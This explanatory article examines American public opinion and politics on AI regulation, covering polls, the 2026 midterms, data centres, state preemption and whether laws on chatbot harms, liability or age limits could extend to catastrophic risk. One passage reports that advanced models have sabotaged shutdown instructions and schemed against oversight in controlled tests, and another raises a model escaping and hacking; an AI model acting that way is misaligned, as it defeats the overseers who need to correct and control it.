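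Neither party has a clear advantage on AI yet. When the Associated Press-NORC Center asked who would do a better job of handling it, 23% of adults chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans and 39% trusted neither. Only 31% approved of how Trump was handling it. In principle a party could win votes by taking up the issue, but supporters of the other party might then turn against regulation, much as conservatives' concern about extinction stayed flat after Trump dismissed the warnings. For now, the two parties' voters agree on a good deal. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans in Labow's sample wanted the government to keep AI under human control, although 76% of Democrats and only 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly.

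Resignation may also weaken demand for laws, because people who think an outcome is inevitable have less reason to contact a politician about it. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that nearly three-quarters of Americans wanted slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, but half expected companies to build expert-level AI with minimal safeguards.

### The midterms and Congress

AI became an issue in the campaign for the November 2026 midterm elections largely because of data centres, which Fortune described as prominent in major races. In the Annenberg survey, 49% of Americans opposed building new data centres in their area and 21% supported it. Residents often object to them because of electricity costs and other local effects, so a candidate could win votes by opposing a data centre without mentioning jobs or extinction. Blocking enough of them would slow AI development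 as a side effect, unless companies built elsewhere.

Voters were also uneasy about AI more broadly. AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that in January, 55% of voters in closely contested Senate races were more concerned about AI's risks, while 19% were more excited about its growth. In June, 74% of likely voters nationally expected AI to become a more important political issue. But surveys taken before an election can't show whether AI changed anyone's vote, and people who expect the issue to matter more may not vote on it themselves.

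Jain thought it was too early to know the political effects. He compared AI to abortion, where polls gave little warning of how badly Republicans would suffer in 2022 from the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights. Voters had already disliked the idea, but it hurt the party much more once it happened. If he is right, a wave of layoffs or a serious accident could quickly turn today's broad but weak support into votes.

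The proposals on frontier AI (the most capable models) circulating in Congress in June differed on two questions on which the public has a fairly clear view. The first was whether companies should have to submit models for review before release. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 65% preferred required review and 22% preferred voluntary review. The second was whether federal law should stop states from regulating AI. Only 16% wanted to stop them, while 50% would let states regulate until Congress acts and 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely.

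Federal proposals to override state laws have nevertheless kept coming back, as one would expect from the argument about issue priority. A policy with 16% support can survive if companies care about it a great deal and most of the voters who dislike it care more about other issues.

### From everyday harms to catastrophe

If voters care more about jobs and children than about extinction, campaigners could start with laws on those subjects and hope that those laws also protect against catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues call this spillover. They compare it with environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually merged into one political agenda. They accept that the analogy is only suggestive and that spillover would take deliberate effort.

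Testing rules passed in response to present harms could later be extended to extinction risks. Suppose the deaths of teenagers who had confided in chatbots led Congress to require independent tests before a model's release. The testing office would need trained staff, access to unreleased models and the legal power to delay a launch. At first it might test how models respond to simulated messages from suicidal teenagers. Congress would have to add tests of whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon or resist being shut down, but the same office could run them.

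Even then the fit would be imperfect. The AI Policy Institute notes that advanced models have sabotaged shutdown instructions and schemed against oversight in controlled tests. Testing for loss of control depends on knowing whether the model is deceiving the inspector, which an inspector checking how a chatbot talks to teenagers may never need to ask.

Liability carries over less well. Suppose an AI company is worth $2 trillion and courts value each human life at only $1 million. The deaths of eight billion people would then amount to $8,000 trillion in damages, but the company could pay no more than the $2 trillion it is worth. Now suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of extinction by one in 10,000. The measure would prevent expected harm of

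$$0.0001 \times \$8{,}000 \text{ trillion} = \$800 \text{ billion},$$

but it would reduce the damages the company could expect to pay by at most

$$0.0001 \times \$2 \text{ trillion} = \$200 \text{ million}.$$

A company that cared only about lawsuits would not spend $1 billion to save $200 million. Even the $200 million overstates the incentive, because nobody would be left to sue after extinction. The same law could work well for a teenager's death, because the family could sue and the company could pay.

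Liability might still help indirectly. If companies had to pay whenever a model escaped and hacked someone, they would have reason to improve their control over models in general. But this would work only if small failures came before large ones and had the same causes.

Other popular measures would not carry over at all. An age limit on chatbots stops a 13-year-old from using a model without changing the model. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that such measures could calm the public without giving governments any new ability to deal with AI. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien has compared the public to a thermostat, because people tend to want less action once the government has acted. If that applies to AI, a weak law could reduce demand for a strong one.

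The choice of everyday harm therefore matters, because a law on retraining or basic income would not give anyone the power to inspect a model. Trippenbach and colleagues' example of spillover starts with suicides linked to chatbots, and a parent who asks how a company checked its chatbot before releasing it is asking about safety testing.
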